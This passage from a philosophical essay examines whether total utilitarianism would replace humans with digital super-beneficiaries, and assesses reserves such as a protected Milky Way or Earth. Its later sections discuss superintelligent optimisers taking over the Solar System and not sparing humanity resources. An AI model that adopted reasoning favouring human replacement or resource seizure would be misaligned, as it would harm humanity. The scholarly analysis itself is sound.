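One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best outcome a 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer a method that equalises the variance, or spread, of each person's numbers. Both methods are meant to give everyone an equal say. This mostly prevents a single being with very strong preferences from outweighing everyone else, but it does much less to prevent a large group from outweighing one person. On the zero-one rule, if living is the woman's best outcome and dying her worst, she has one vote against 6,000.

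Shulman and Bostrom object that equal say could give a thermostat as much weight as a person, and that it ignores the emotions by which we normally judge how much someone wants something. Counting emotion and psychological complexity would favour the woman over the star-minds, but engineers could presumably build minds with more of both than she has. Shulman and Bostrom also consider weighting preferences by bargaining power, which would protect humans while they remained powerful, but they think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

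Some of the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad questioned whether we can compare human and digital welfare at all. If we can't, no total includes both, so a total utilitarian has no grounds either for replacing humans with digital minds or for preferring humans.

### Are any goods tied to human life?

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could surpass us in most of the goods that appear on objective lists. On one account, the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans, and a digital mind could carry out such plans without getting tired or distracted. It could also begin life knowing a great deal about morality and always wanting to do the right thing. Friendship is more complicated, but they suggest it might consist of things like loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past, which software could perhaps sustain far longer than we can. Hybrid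 theories count these goods only when the person wants or enjoys them, and minds designed to love what they are good at would meet that condition.

Even if a relationship is valuable because it is with a particular person, a man's marriage doesn't count for more than 120 relationships between digital minds, because digital minds could love particular individuals too. A man who loves his wife doesn't want a better wife, and no number of happy digital couples would compensate him for losing her. But if his marriage is good for him because it is with her, the digital minds' relationships are good for them for the same kind of reason.

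A continuing history is a more promising candidate, because new minds can't have a human past. People care about passing on a language or a religion, and some projects make sense only if later generations continue them. If taking part in such a history belongs on the list, it is good for the people who take part, but a utilitarian still has to ask whether they gain over 120 times as much from it as digital minds would from traditions of their own. Digital minds might also continue our traditions, especially if the first of them were emulations of people.

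Human history continuing might also matter even if it makes nobody better off. Many of us probably believe something like this, but it isn't a claim about welfare. Utilitarians hold that outcomes are better or worse only because of how well things go for someone. A person who also values humanity's survival for its own sake has given up that view, and would still need to say how much welfare they would sacrifice to ensure humanity survives.

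### Does flourishing require a human nature?

Perfectionism, the account based on flourishing, comes closest to giving humans a special place, though this depends on whose nature counts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who says that perfectionism could apply to any creature, so that the best life for a cat depends on what makes a cat a cat. They extend the idea to Voyager, a 2023 AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves instructions for each new item it learns to make. Voyager's designers built it to keep adding to its skills, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on a perfectionist view it, or something like it, could come to have significant welfare.

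If we measure flourishing by how fully a being realises its own nature, no being can score more than 100%, which rules out Nozick's utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom agree that it is unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. But simple natures are presumably easier to fulfil than complicated ones, so engineers could mass-produce beings with very undemanding natures, and every one of them would flourish completely. Minds that want only fourteen stars raise the same problem.

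A perfectionist could instead say that only the development of human nature counts. Replacing us would then destroy all the welfare there is, but it would also follow that nothing could be good or bad for a dog or any other non-human, which few utilitarians would accept. Even on this view, utilitarians might replace us with software. If human nature consists of human ways of thinking and caring, an emulation of a human brain has it too, and may need far fewer resources than we do. The view rules out this replacement only if human nature requires a living human body. Its defenders would then have to explain why an emulation's life could not go well or badly, even if it really could love and grieve as we do.

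## Which ways of adding up welfare would keep humans?

A utilitarian who can't save humanity by changing what counts as welfare could try changing how to add it up. Population axiologies are theories that rank outcomes in which different beings, or different numbers of beings, exist, and many of them don't simply sum everyone's welfare. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tests the main ones against a single exchange. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. Under Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human with ten of these beings improves any population, if nothing else about it changes.

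Anyone who accepts this for one human has to accept it for all of them. Hong imagines a universe with enough resources for 100 humans. Each swap replaces one human with 10 super-beneficiaries, so after a hundred swaps the universe contains 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. According to the principle, each population is better than the one before. Most philosophers think "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If so, the population without humans is better than the original and every mixture in between. To keep even one human, an axiology has to imply that at least one of the swaps is not an improvement.

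### Which axiologies reject the swap?

Suppose the human has a welfare of 1 and each replacement has a welfare of 100. The table shows the value of each side of the swap on its own.

| Axiology | One human | Ten replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (nothing above human level counts) | 1 | 10 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 |
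| Critical level of 50 | −49 | 500 |
| Critical level of 105 | −104 | −50 |
| Critical level of 120 | −119 | −200 |

On the average view, a population with higher average welfare is better. The first of Hong's hundred swaps raises the average from 1 to about 10, and the last raises it from 99.9 to 100. An average utilitarian would therefore prefer one super-beneficiary to any number of humans, but would have no reason to fill the galaxies, since a thousand super-beneficiaries are no better than one.

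The exception is a population that already contains many beings with a welfare of 1,000. Ten newcomers with 100 each would then pull the average down, so the swap would make things worse. This doesn't protect the human, because removing her and creating nobody would raise the average. Parfit found a similar feature of the view absurd. On this view, if the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone since, having happy children today would make the world worse, so we would need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have them.

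Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to take the square root of each being's welfare before adding. Raising a human from 1 to 4 then adds 1 to the total, while raising a super-beneficiary from 100 to 103 adds only about 0.15. This favours humans when the question is which existing being to help. But the swap creates new beings, and each super-beneficiary with a welfare of 100 adds 10 to the total. Hong points out that the swap would be an improvement even if welfare above the best human level added nothing, since ten lives as good as the best human life are better than one. The swap is also an improvement on any version of prioritarianism in which a happy life has some positive value and more welfare never makes it less valuable.

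Critical-level views count only welfare above a fixed level, c, and subtract any shortfall below it. The human contributes 1 − c and the replacements contribute 10 × (100 − c). The swap is an improvement if

1,000 − 10c > 1 − c

which is true whenever c is less than 111. If c is higher than that, the human is better than her replacements, but both are bad, and an empty universe would be better than either. In fact, any critical level above 1 implies that this happy human makes the world worse by existing. A critical-level utilitarian can thus protect humans from these super-beneficiaries only by adopting a standard on which humanity should die out anyway.

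High critical levels have other unpleasant implications. If c is 111, creating one tormented being with a welfare of −50 adds −161, while creating two happy humans adds −220, so creating the tormented being would be better. Philosophers call this a sadistic conclusion, and *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that critical-level views can't avoid certain versions of it. The paper also discusses replacing the single level with a range, so that adding a life within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Suppose one population is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range extends above 111, the swap is no longer an improvement, but keeping the human isn't better either.

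According to the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, variable value theories resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Both features count against humans. When there are few beings, replacing a human with ten super-beneficiaries greatly increases the total. Once there are many super-beneficiaries, another being of any kind adds little value, but adding a human lowers the average. Hong concludes that, on such a view, we shouldn't then let additional humans exist even if they used no resources.

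Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive axiologies, on which a world's value is the sum of what each being contributes, from non-additive ones such as the average view. This difference may matter less than it seems in a large universe. If N other beings exist with average welfare A, adding a being with welfare w changes the average by (w − A)/(N + 1), so the addition is good if w is above A and bad if it is below. When N is very large, an average utilitarian therefore makes roughly the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian whose critical level is A.

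None of this shows that we should accept replacement. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that several mathematical proofs show that no axiology can satisfy all of our most compelling intuitions about populations. Since every axiology violates at least one of these intuitions, it could be reasonable to accept one that implies we should keep humans, even if it has strange implications elsewhere.

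### Does it matter whether the new beings already exist?

Person-affecting views look like the best candidates. They hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, Beneficent Replacement is false. The ten new beings would have wonderful lives, but they wouldn't be worse off if nobody created them, because they wouldn't exist. Killing the human, if she is already alive, is worse for her and better for nobody.

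The strict view gives less protection to humans who haven't been born. Suppose the next generation could be either humans or super-beneficiaries. No member of either generation exists in both outcomes, so neither outcome is better for any of them. Hong argues that the outcomes can't be equally good either. Imagine a third outcome that differs from the super-beneficiary one only in that one super-beneficiary, Super Siri, is 100 times happier. It is better than the original because it is better for Super Siri. If the original were exactly as good as the human outcome, the third outcome would have to be better than the human outcome too. But it isn't better for anyone, since Super Siri doesn't exist in the human outcome. On the strict view, the two futures are therefore incomparable, and we have no reason to prefer human descendants to digital ones. On this view, it is wrong to kill people to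 make room for super-beneficiaries, but not to stop having children voluntarily, provided the people now alive are no worse off.

Ralf Bader defends a related view, on which populations can be compared only if they are the same size. This blocks the exchange of one human for ten super-beneficiaries. It wouldn't obviously block a one-for-one exchange, which keeps the population the same size and replaces a human with a welfare of 1 with a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 100.

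Strict person-affecting views also have trouble with ordinary decisions. In a case from Parfit, exploiting the environment would give everyone now alive a welfare of 110 and everyone in the next generation 50. Conserving it would give everyone now alive 100, and different people would be born, also with 100 each. Exploitation is worse for nobody, because the people with 50 would not otherwise have existed, yet most of us think we ought to conserve. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict view because it also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

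A more moderate view gives extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else. But for the human in Hong's example to outweigh her ten replacements, her welfare would have to count more than 1,000 times as much as theirs. For the eight billion people now alive to outweigh the 10^58 emulated lives in Bostrom's estimate, if those lives were as good as ours, each person's welfare would need a weight of over 10^48, which hardly anyone who favors extra weight for existing people would have in mind.

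Asymmetric views give us a reason not to create miserable beings but no matching reason to create happy ones. They would justify large sacrifices by humans to avoid creating digital minds that suffer terribly, as would negative utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom note that some versions also require the future as a whole to contain at least as much happiness as suffering. That could bring back the case for super-beneficiaries. If the future contains a million units of suffering, offsetting it would take a million happy humans with a welfare of 1 each, or 10,000 super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 100 each.

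The more serious limitation is that person-affecting views favour humans mainly over beings who don't exist yet. Once super-beneficiaries exist, giving them resources is better for someone. If some energy could give an existing human 1 unit of welfare or existing super-beneficiaries 1,000 units in total, a person-affecting utilitarian has to give it to the super-beneficiaries.

One response is never to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom describe Nicholas Agar's argument that we have a reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would dominate ours. But on a person-affecting view, this protects only people who will exist whatever we decide. If the harm comes several generations later, the decision will probably have changed which people are born, and those people can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Refusing to create super-beneficiaries also fails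 completely if anyone else creates them. A person-affecting utilitarian who had tried to prevent their creation would then have to help hand humanity's resources over to them.

This is also a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, including digital minds, who can copy themselves quickly. Shulman and Bostrom argue that equal payments would soon have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government tried to benefit everyone equally instead, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. With equal voting rights, digital minds would soon have an enormous majority. Limits on copying might solve these problems without treating humans as superior, since we would probably limit human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

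Bostrom argues that person-affecting utilitarians also have a reason to want resources beyond Earth, because people now alive could benefit from them. Future technology might stop ageing and let some of us live long enough to use those resources. Suppose this gave you a 1% chance of gaining a billion years of good experience. The expected gain would be ten million years, compared with the 40 or so that Bostrom takes an average person to have left. This comparison assumes that the billionth year is worth about as much as the first. Bostrom thinks extra money soon stops helping much, but that longer life and greater mental powers might not. If Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies were shared equally, each person now alive would get about two and a half. A person-affecting utilitarian might therefore compete with a total utilitarian for the same galaxies, and would be in more of a hurry, because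 people now alive could die before they benefit.

### Could fairness to groups protect humans?

Hong is convinced that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, and looks for a theory that implies this while still counting only welfare. His proposal, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. In one of his examples, the choice is between a nature reserve, which would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, and a shopping mall, which would give 1,000 humans an extra unit each but eliminate the bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people think building it would be worse. Group prioritarianism can explain this by taking the square root of each group's total welfare before adding. If humans already have ten billion units, another 1,000 adds about 0.005 to overall value, whereas losing the bears' 500 units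 subtracts about 22.

The same reasoning gives humans a share of the universe. Let x be the fraction of resources that goes to humans, and suppose super-beneficiaries get k times as much welfare from each unit of resources. Overall value is then proportional to

√x + √(k(1 − x))

Value is highest when moving a little more to either group makes no difference, which happens when

1/(2√x) = √k/(2√(1 − x))

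Squaring both sides and rearranging gives 1 − x = kx, so the best share for humans is

x = 1/(1 + k)

In Hong's example k is 1,000, so humans get about 0.1%. If k were 10,000, they would get 0.01%, the same share as in the split Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Hong finds the match striking, but Shulman and Bostrom chose their figure as an illustration, and any small share would match some value of k.

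If we add up the logarithm of each group's welfare instead, the best split gives each group half. The logarithm of k(1 − x) is the logarithm of k plus the logarithm of 1 − x, so k no longer affects the best split. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so losing a group entirely would be infinitely bad. Adding a constant to each group's welfare before taking the logarithm would avoid this, and the best split would still be nearly even if both groups could have a lot of welfare.

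Other functions give almost any answer in between, and some give far more extreme ones. If we raise each group's welfare to a power p between 0 and 1, the human share is 1/(1 + k^(p/(1−p))). If k is 1,000, humans get about 32% when p is 0.1 and about one part in 10^27 when p is 0.9. We can't work out which power to use from the polar bear example or from our sense that groups deserve fair treatment.

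Taking the square root doesn't save anyone in Hong's universe of 100 humans. The ideal human share of resources there is 0.1%, enough for a tenth of a person. Overall value is about 315.6 with one human left and about 316.2 with none, so group prioritarianism also favours replacing the last human. At least one human survives only if the universe could support more than 250. With resources for eight billion, the best split keeps about eight million.

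The share also shrinks as the alternatives to humans improve. If k is 1,000, humans get the equivalent of 20 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. If k is above 20 billion, they get less than one galaxy. If k is 10^23, the ratio of emulated to biological lives in Bostrom's estimates, the human share of Ord's 10^21 to 10^23 stars would be between a hundredth of a star and one star. Even a hundredth of the Sun's output is far more energy than reaches Earth, so people could live well on it, but better technology could always shrink the share further.

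Much also depends on what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to the same one, and both favour replacement. If humans are one group and equally efficient digital minds form m groups, the human share falls to 1/(1 + mk), so humans would get about a thousandth as much with a thousand digital groups as with one. Dividing humanity into more groups would raise its share.

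Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, as the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He also thinks we should decide which groups matter partly by which distributions of resources seem right. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis's theory relies on how similar possible worlds are, and he judged their similarity partly by which of those statements seem true. This may be a reasonable way to develop a theory, but if we choose the groups so that humans survive, we can't also use the theory as an independent reason why humans should survive.

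Hong needs another principle to stop people from creating value just by dividing others into groups. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare begins to oppress its bald members slightly, so that they become a separate group with 499 units while everyone else has 500. The sum of square roots rises from about 32 to about 45, even though bald people are worse off and nobody is better off. Hong therefore treats outcomes that contain different groups as incomparable. Oppressing bald people then no longer makes the world better, but he admits that it doesn't make the world worse either.

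This principle gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries. If they do come to exist, it is better for humans to keep a share than to die out, because the human group exists in both outcomes and does worse if humans die out. Group prioritarianism thus protects humans at the point where person-affecting views stop protecting them. However, if each set of ten replacements formed a new group, replacing humans would make the world neither better nor worse. Hong replies that we couldn't really create so many separate groups, because we would have to treat each one completely differently. But engineers might well be able to create a great many such groups, since Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat.

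Hong acknowledges another problem, which arises when a few rich royals live alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If that population is large enough, its total welfare exceeds the royals', so group prioritarianism could favour adding one mediocre life to the royal family over doubling everyone else's welfare. Hong considers giving less weight to a group's size when calculating its welfare, but he is also tempted to accept the result. Humans are a privileged few compared with insects, and a theory that always favoured the masses might give insects all our resources. But we are the masses compared with super-beneficiaries, so his theory has to favour small, fortunate groups enough to protect us from insects without giving super-beneficiaries everything.

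### What if there is a limit to how good things can get?

Total utilitarianism sets no limit on how valuable the future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a view linear if the most value a civilisation can achieve rises in proportion to its resources. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. A linear view implies that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Many people find that fanatical, which is one reason to think value has an upper limit.

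A limit on the value of welfare doesn't by itself make it better to keep humans. Suppose a total welfare of W has a value of W/(W + 1), which approaches 1 as W grows but never reaches it. One human with a welfare of 1 has a value of 0.5, and replacements with a total welfare of 1,000 have a value of 0.999. Replacement is still better, though only about twice as good instead of a thousand times as good. A utilitarian would be indifferent only if the extra welfare added no value at all.

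A limit makes risky replacements less attractive. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the best feasible value on a bounded view and 0.01% on an unbounded one. Suppose someone could gamble this utopia on an attempt at the best feasible future, and failure would mean extinction. On the bounded view, the attempt would be worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of success. On the unbounded view, any chance above one in 10,000 would be enough.

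Even this effect disappears if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Anything we do would then change its total value only slightly. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a thousand times more welfare from us would still add about a thousand times more value.

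The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this can lead us to reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of overall goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. This approach also leaves open whether to subtract bad things from good things before or after applying the limit.

If we subtract first, a tiny change can make an enormous difference. A future with a million galaxies full of suffering, exactly balanced by other galaxies full of happiness, would have a net value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make this future almost as good as possible, which is hard to believe. Such views may also favour extinction if there is no comparable limit on how bad things can get. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the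 best is good, extinction is better than a gamble between the two whenever the chance of the worst is above about one in 10,000.

If we apply a limit to good and bad things separately, a small amount of suffering can greatly reduce the value of a future of any size. In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars in which one part in 10^22, the equivalent of one star system, is bad. If one good star system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit, and the same rule applies to bad things, one bad system gets more than halfway to the lower limit. Subtracting the bad from the good then leaves the civilisation with less than half the possible value, even though it is almost entirely good.

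On this view, common-sense utopia could be better than a universe full of super-beneficiaries if a few of the super-beneficiaries suffered. But humans suffer too, so if engineers could build minds that felt no pain, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, replacing us with a modest number of those minds might be better than letting us continue, even if they were no happier than we are and used only one star.

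## How much would be lost by setting aside a region for humans?

Someone who can't find a version of utilitarianism that protects humans could look for a compromise. If humans kept a small region and everything else were used to produce value, both sides might get nearly all they want. Philosophers have made three main proposals of this kind.

Bostrom made the first proposal in *Superintelligence*, after describing how a hedonistic AI might turn everything into hedonium. In the passage Haggstrom quotes, he suggests setting aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". Humans and other animals could live there for billions of years, and perhaps become something better than human, while a hundred billion other galaxies were devoted to pleasure. Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers this doesn't always put morality first, but he thinks they could still give it great weight, since the result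 is nearly as good "in fractional terms".

Under the second proposal, humans get 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they say, it may be over 90% as good as humans having everything. If there are a hundred billion galaxies, the human share is ten million of them, or over a hundred million stars for each person now alive.

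The 99.99% follows if value rises in proportion to resources. The 90% is a rough judgement about what humans want, but a similar number results if humans gain equally from every tenfold increase in resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Going from that to the light of 10^22 stars, the middle of Ord's range, takes about 31 tenfold increases. Humans who kept 0.01% would give up four of these and still get 87% of the possible gain. By the same rule, the Milky Way would give them 65% of it and the Solar System 30%. Someone who wanted nothing beyond Earth would lose nothing in any of these cases, while someone who wanted as many human descendants as possible would lose at least 99.99%.

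### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) make the most general proposal. They imagine that humans find a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do its own moral reasoning, so they must give it a goal. Baum and Owe would have it preserve Earth and some of the surrounding space for humans and other life from Earth, and rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to contain as much value as possible. They circulated the paper as a preprint. Baum's *Publications* page lists an article with the same title, by Baum alone, in the journal *Futures* in April 2026.

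The proposal doesn't specify where to draw the boundary, what to maximise outside it, or what to do inside it. To a total utilitarian, the choice of what to maximise outside may matter more than where the boundary lies. If the goal there were to maximise biodiversity, for instance, far more welfare could be lost outside than in any reserve.

Baum and Owe think neither side would lose much. The Sun is one of 10^11 to 10^12 stars in the Milky Way, which is one of 10^11 to 10^12 galaxies. Humans have done very little beyond the Solar System other than observe it and send five probes toward it. A reserve might limit future space missions and astronomy, but most of life on Earth could go on much as before.

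A total utilitarian would lose much more under some variants of the proposal. Suppose an AI has already optimised 1% of the universe when it discovers a method that works twice as well. Baum and Owe suggest that it could leave that 1% as it is and use the new method only further out, a structure they call the Earth-Cosmos Ternary. Repeating this indefinitely gives an Infinary. Leaving the first 1% as it is would forgo half of what that part of the universe could achieve, a loss fifty times as large as Shulman and Bostrom's human share.

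In another variant, the Pienary, people with different moral views each get a share of the universe to optimise as they like, so they don't have to agree on a goal. However, a total utilitarian who got half the universe could lose up to half of all attainable welfare, depending on what the others did with their shares.

Baum and Owe also propose preserving any other places that turn out to be inhabited or otherwise special. This would leave holes in the optimised region, like those in Swiss cheese, hence the name Indigenous Cosmic Cheese. If one star in a million needed its own reserve, the holes would add up to 100,000 Milky Ways. Aliens might also have better moral values than ours, in which case a second wave of optimisation could spread from their planet and redo the work of the first.

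### Fractions and lives

The size of the loss from a reserve depends on whether we measure it as a fraction of the total or as a number of lives. If there are a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and Bostrom's 10^58 emulated lives are spread evenly among the stars, each star could support 10^36 lives. For comparison, the last column of the table uses Bostrom's assumptions about habitable planets to estimate how many biological humans could live in each reserve.

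| Reserve | Fraction of everything | Emulated lives forgone | Biological lives in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's share of sunlight (4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output) | 4.5 × 10^-32 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^16 |
| Solar System | 10^-22 | 10^36 | 10^16, if people live only on Earth |
| Milky Way | 10^-11 | 10^47 | 10^26 |
| 0.01% of everything | 10^-4 | 10^54 | 10^33 |

These numbers are rough. If the 10^58 lives came from only 10^20 stars, the top of Bostrom's range, the Milky Way would account for 10^49 of them. But the absolute losses stay large under any plausible correction. Even letting Earth keep its sunlight would prevent about 45 billion emulated lives for every human life it makes possible.

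One galaxy in a hundred billion is a negligible fraction, but it represents 10^47 lives, more than 10^37 times the number of people alive today. Haggstrom argues that only the lives matter, because the other galaxies will be full of hedonium whichever option Bostrom chooses and so can't count in favour of either. Bostrom would be deciding whether the Milky Way should contain, say, 10^24 thriving beings or 10^45 even happier ones. Haggstrom suggests that choosing the smaller number would be an immoral act that dwarfs every other on our planet. He compares the appeal to fractions to justifying a murder by pointing out that over seven billion other people are still alive.

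This seems right as a point about total utilitarianism, because the theory compares totals, and the difference between the two totals is 10^47 lives however many other galaxies there are. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, though he isn't sure what he would do if the choice were his. He objects that someone who keeps it can't claim to be giving morality great weight.

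Bostrom could make this claim if he scored each future by the share of the best possible total that it achieves, and then weighed that score against the interests of humans. Even if human interests had only 1% of the weight, they would easily justify a reserve that lowered the moral score by one part in a hundred billion. Oddly, though, if astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was ten times larger than they had thought, this scoring would make saving a given number of lives matter only a tenth as much, though to a total utilitarian it would matter as much as before. The fraction is relevant to a total utilitarian mainly when a reserve brings some benefit, such as human cooperation that makes it more likely that the rest of the universe is put to use.

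Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives a similar argument about AIs that might take over the Solar System. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the solar energy available to such an AI. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't send you that just because he can afford it. A total utilitarian AI would at least care about human welfare, but it would consider another use of the sunlight better.

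The table also assumes that people in the reserve produce almost no welfare by cosmic standards. If they filled the Milky Way with happy emulated people and got half as much welfare from it as an optimiser would, the loss would be half as large. The loss could also be much larger than in the table, since a galaxy that can support 10^47 happy lives can presumably support a comparable number of miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures to prevent the efficient mass production of suffering, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off. They expect this to be acceptable because humans can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives. A total utilitarian might therefore insist on some power to intervene inside the reserve.

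Neither measure of the loss works if the future could contain infinite value. Infinity plus any number is still infinity, so a universe with a reserve and a universe without one could have the same total. Baum and Owe point out that current physics suggests infinite value may be impossible, but even a small chance of it is a problem for a theory that adds up value. They leave this problem open, and it affects every comparison of totals, including the original argument for replacing humans.

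### What would happen to the Sun?

Keeping Earth habitable limits what anyone else can do with the Sun. The table's first row assumes that Earth needs only the light that falls on it. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, the shell would need a hole to let sunlight reach Earth. Otherwise Earth would get only infrared, the heat that the collectors give off after using the light.

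A hole in the shell might not be enough to keep Earth habitable. If the shell were inside Earth's orbit and gave off its heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from the shell's infrared as it now gets from sunlight. With the light through the hole, Earth would get about twice the energy it gets today and become far too hot for us. The builders would have to send the heat elsewhere, which might make the collectors less efficient.

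Far more would be lost by sparing Earth if collecting sunlight isn't the best use of the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. It also cites a theoretical limit on computing speed that depends on a computer's total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Since stars release so little of their mass as light, an optimiser might do better to take the Sun apart. But people on Earth need it to keep shining, so sparing Earth would then mean leaving nearly the whole Sun intact, a loss of 10^36 lives instead of 4.5 × 10^26, even if humans never used anything beyond their own planet.

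A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thinks humans probably won't dismantle the Sun if they remain in power, since most people will want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. Artificial light might let them stay on Earth after the Sun is dismantled, which would sacrifice far fewer resources than leaving the Sun intact. But an Earth without the Sun in its sky may not be what those people want.

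### How much would a delay cost?

Sustaining humans could also slow expansion at the beginning, when only the Solar System's resources are available, because resources used to keep people alive can't be used to build or launch probes.

Suppose the reachable universe stays usable for a billion years, and that resources go to waste until someone arrives, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. Delaying everything by a year then loses a billionth of the total, equal to a hundred galaxies or 10^49 lives. Giving humans the Milky Way loses as much as a delay of less than four days. If the universe stayed usable for a trillion years instead, giving up the Milky Way would be equivalent to a ten-year delay.

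It might be possible to sustain humans with almost no delay. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would need about six hours of the Sun's energy, and sparing the light that falls on Earth would add about ten microseconds. But on the billion-year assumption, even a ten-microsecond delay loses 3 × 10^36 lives, about seven billion times as many as Earth's share of the sunlight could ever support.

Other delays could be much longer. If the whole Solar System were off limits, colonisers might have to make most of their probes at Proxima Centauri, the next nearest star, 4.25 light years away. At half the speed of light, the first ship would take eight and a half years to arrive, and the delay would lose about 850 times as many resources as reserving the Milky Way for humans. Asking everyone on Earth whether they accept the bargain could also lose more resources than the reserve would, if it took a year.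 A utilitarian designing a reserve should therefore worry less about its size than about whether the probes can leave before the boundary closes.

A total utilitarian who cared enough about avoiding delay might want to let everyone now alive die and later raise new humans from stored embryos. Humanity would still survive as a species and could have its reserve.

One might object that, by this reasoning, the beings who replaced us would have to make sacrifices for a still larger future, as would their successors, so nobody would ever enjoy the results. But if the reachable universe is finite, there will eventually be no larger future to make sacrifices for. Beings could also do very well during long periods between the sacrifices. The objection is more serious if each generation mistakenly believes that a larger future is still to come.

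### Why not optimise Earth too?

The obvious objection to a reserve is that it wastes the resources inside it. Baum and Owe compare this to the argument that planting a forest might do more good than keeping the desert it would replace. If natural places matter because they are rich in life, a place with more life is better, whatever was there before. They accept this logic, and agree that anyone who thinks we should always maximise value must consider a reserve a mistake. They also reject the easiest defence of a reserve, because they think it is wrong to favour humans merely for belonging to our species. They still find the case for a reserve compelling, but say they can't definitively refute the opposing view.

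Their best reply is that preservation may itself be valuable. Earth has a living biosphere and, as far as anyone knows, most other planets have nothing like it. Preservation could therefore be worth more than optimisation on Earth but nowhere else, in which case a reserve would be the best possible arrangement. On the figures in the table, preserving Earth would have to be worth more than 4.5 × 10^26 lives, or 10^36 if it requires leaving the Sun intact. Someone who values things other than welfare could accept this, but a total utilitarian can't.

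Humans could also live alongside optimised beings with no boundary between them. Humans might get help with their problems, and the optimised beings might enjoy having us around as pets or historical curiosities. Baum and Owe doubt that this would be better. They find it hard to see much value in preserving life from Earth without preserving Earth, and suspect that beings who liked us as pets would enjoy us even more in something like a wildlife park. They allow that the boundary could be somewhat blurry, so that each side could benefit from contact.

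This reply depends on caring about Earth as well as the people who live on it. Someone who cared only about keeping people alive might prefer to have them live in compact habitats among digital minds. A human body uses about 100 watts, whereas roughly 20 million watts of sunlight reach Earth for each person alive. Even though crops can capture only a little of this energy, people in such habitats could probably live well on a small fraction of that sunlight. This would use fewer resources than preserving a planet, but it would leave humans without a place of their own to retreat to if the arrangement went badly.

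### Would the boundary hold?

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both sides than to stop one side from trampling the other later. Faster-thinking minds would vastly outnumber humans. The argument for taking the reserve would also become simpler. Before the split, a total utilitarian might accept a reserve to get human cooperation. Once the other galaxies are in use, that cooperation may no longer be worth anything, but the Milky Way could still support 10^47 additional lives.

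One of their suggestions is to make sure that most digital minds have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design the next generation. They compare humans in such a world to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family, all of whom we think it acceptable to protect despite the expense. But they also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to agree to give up resources for our benefit. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to support existing institutions. A total utilitarian would also worry that minds built never to reconsider the boundary would keep respecting it even if they had good reason to think it was a mistake.

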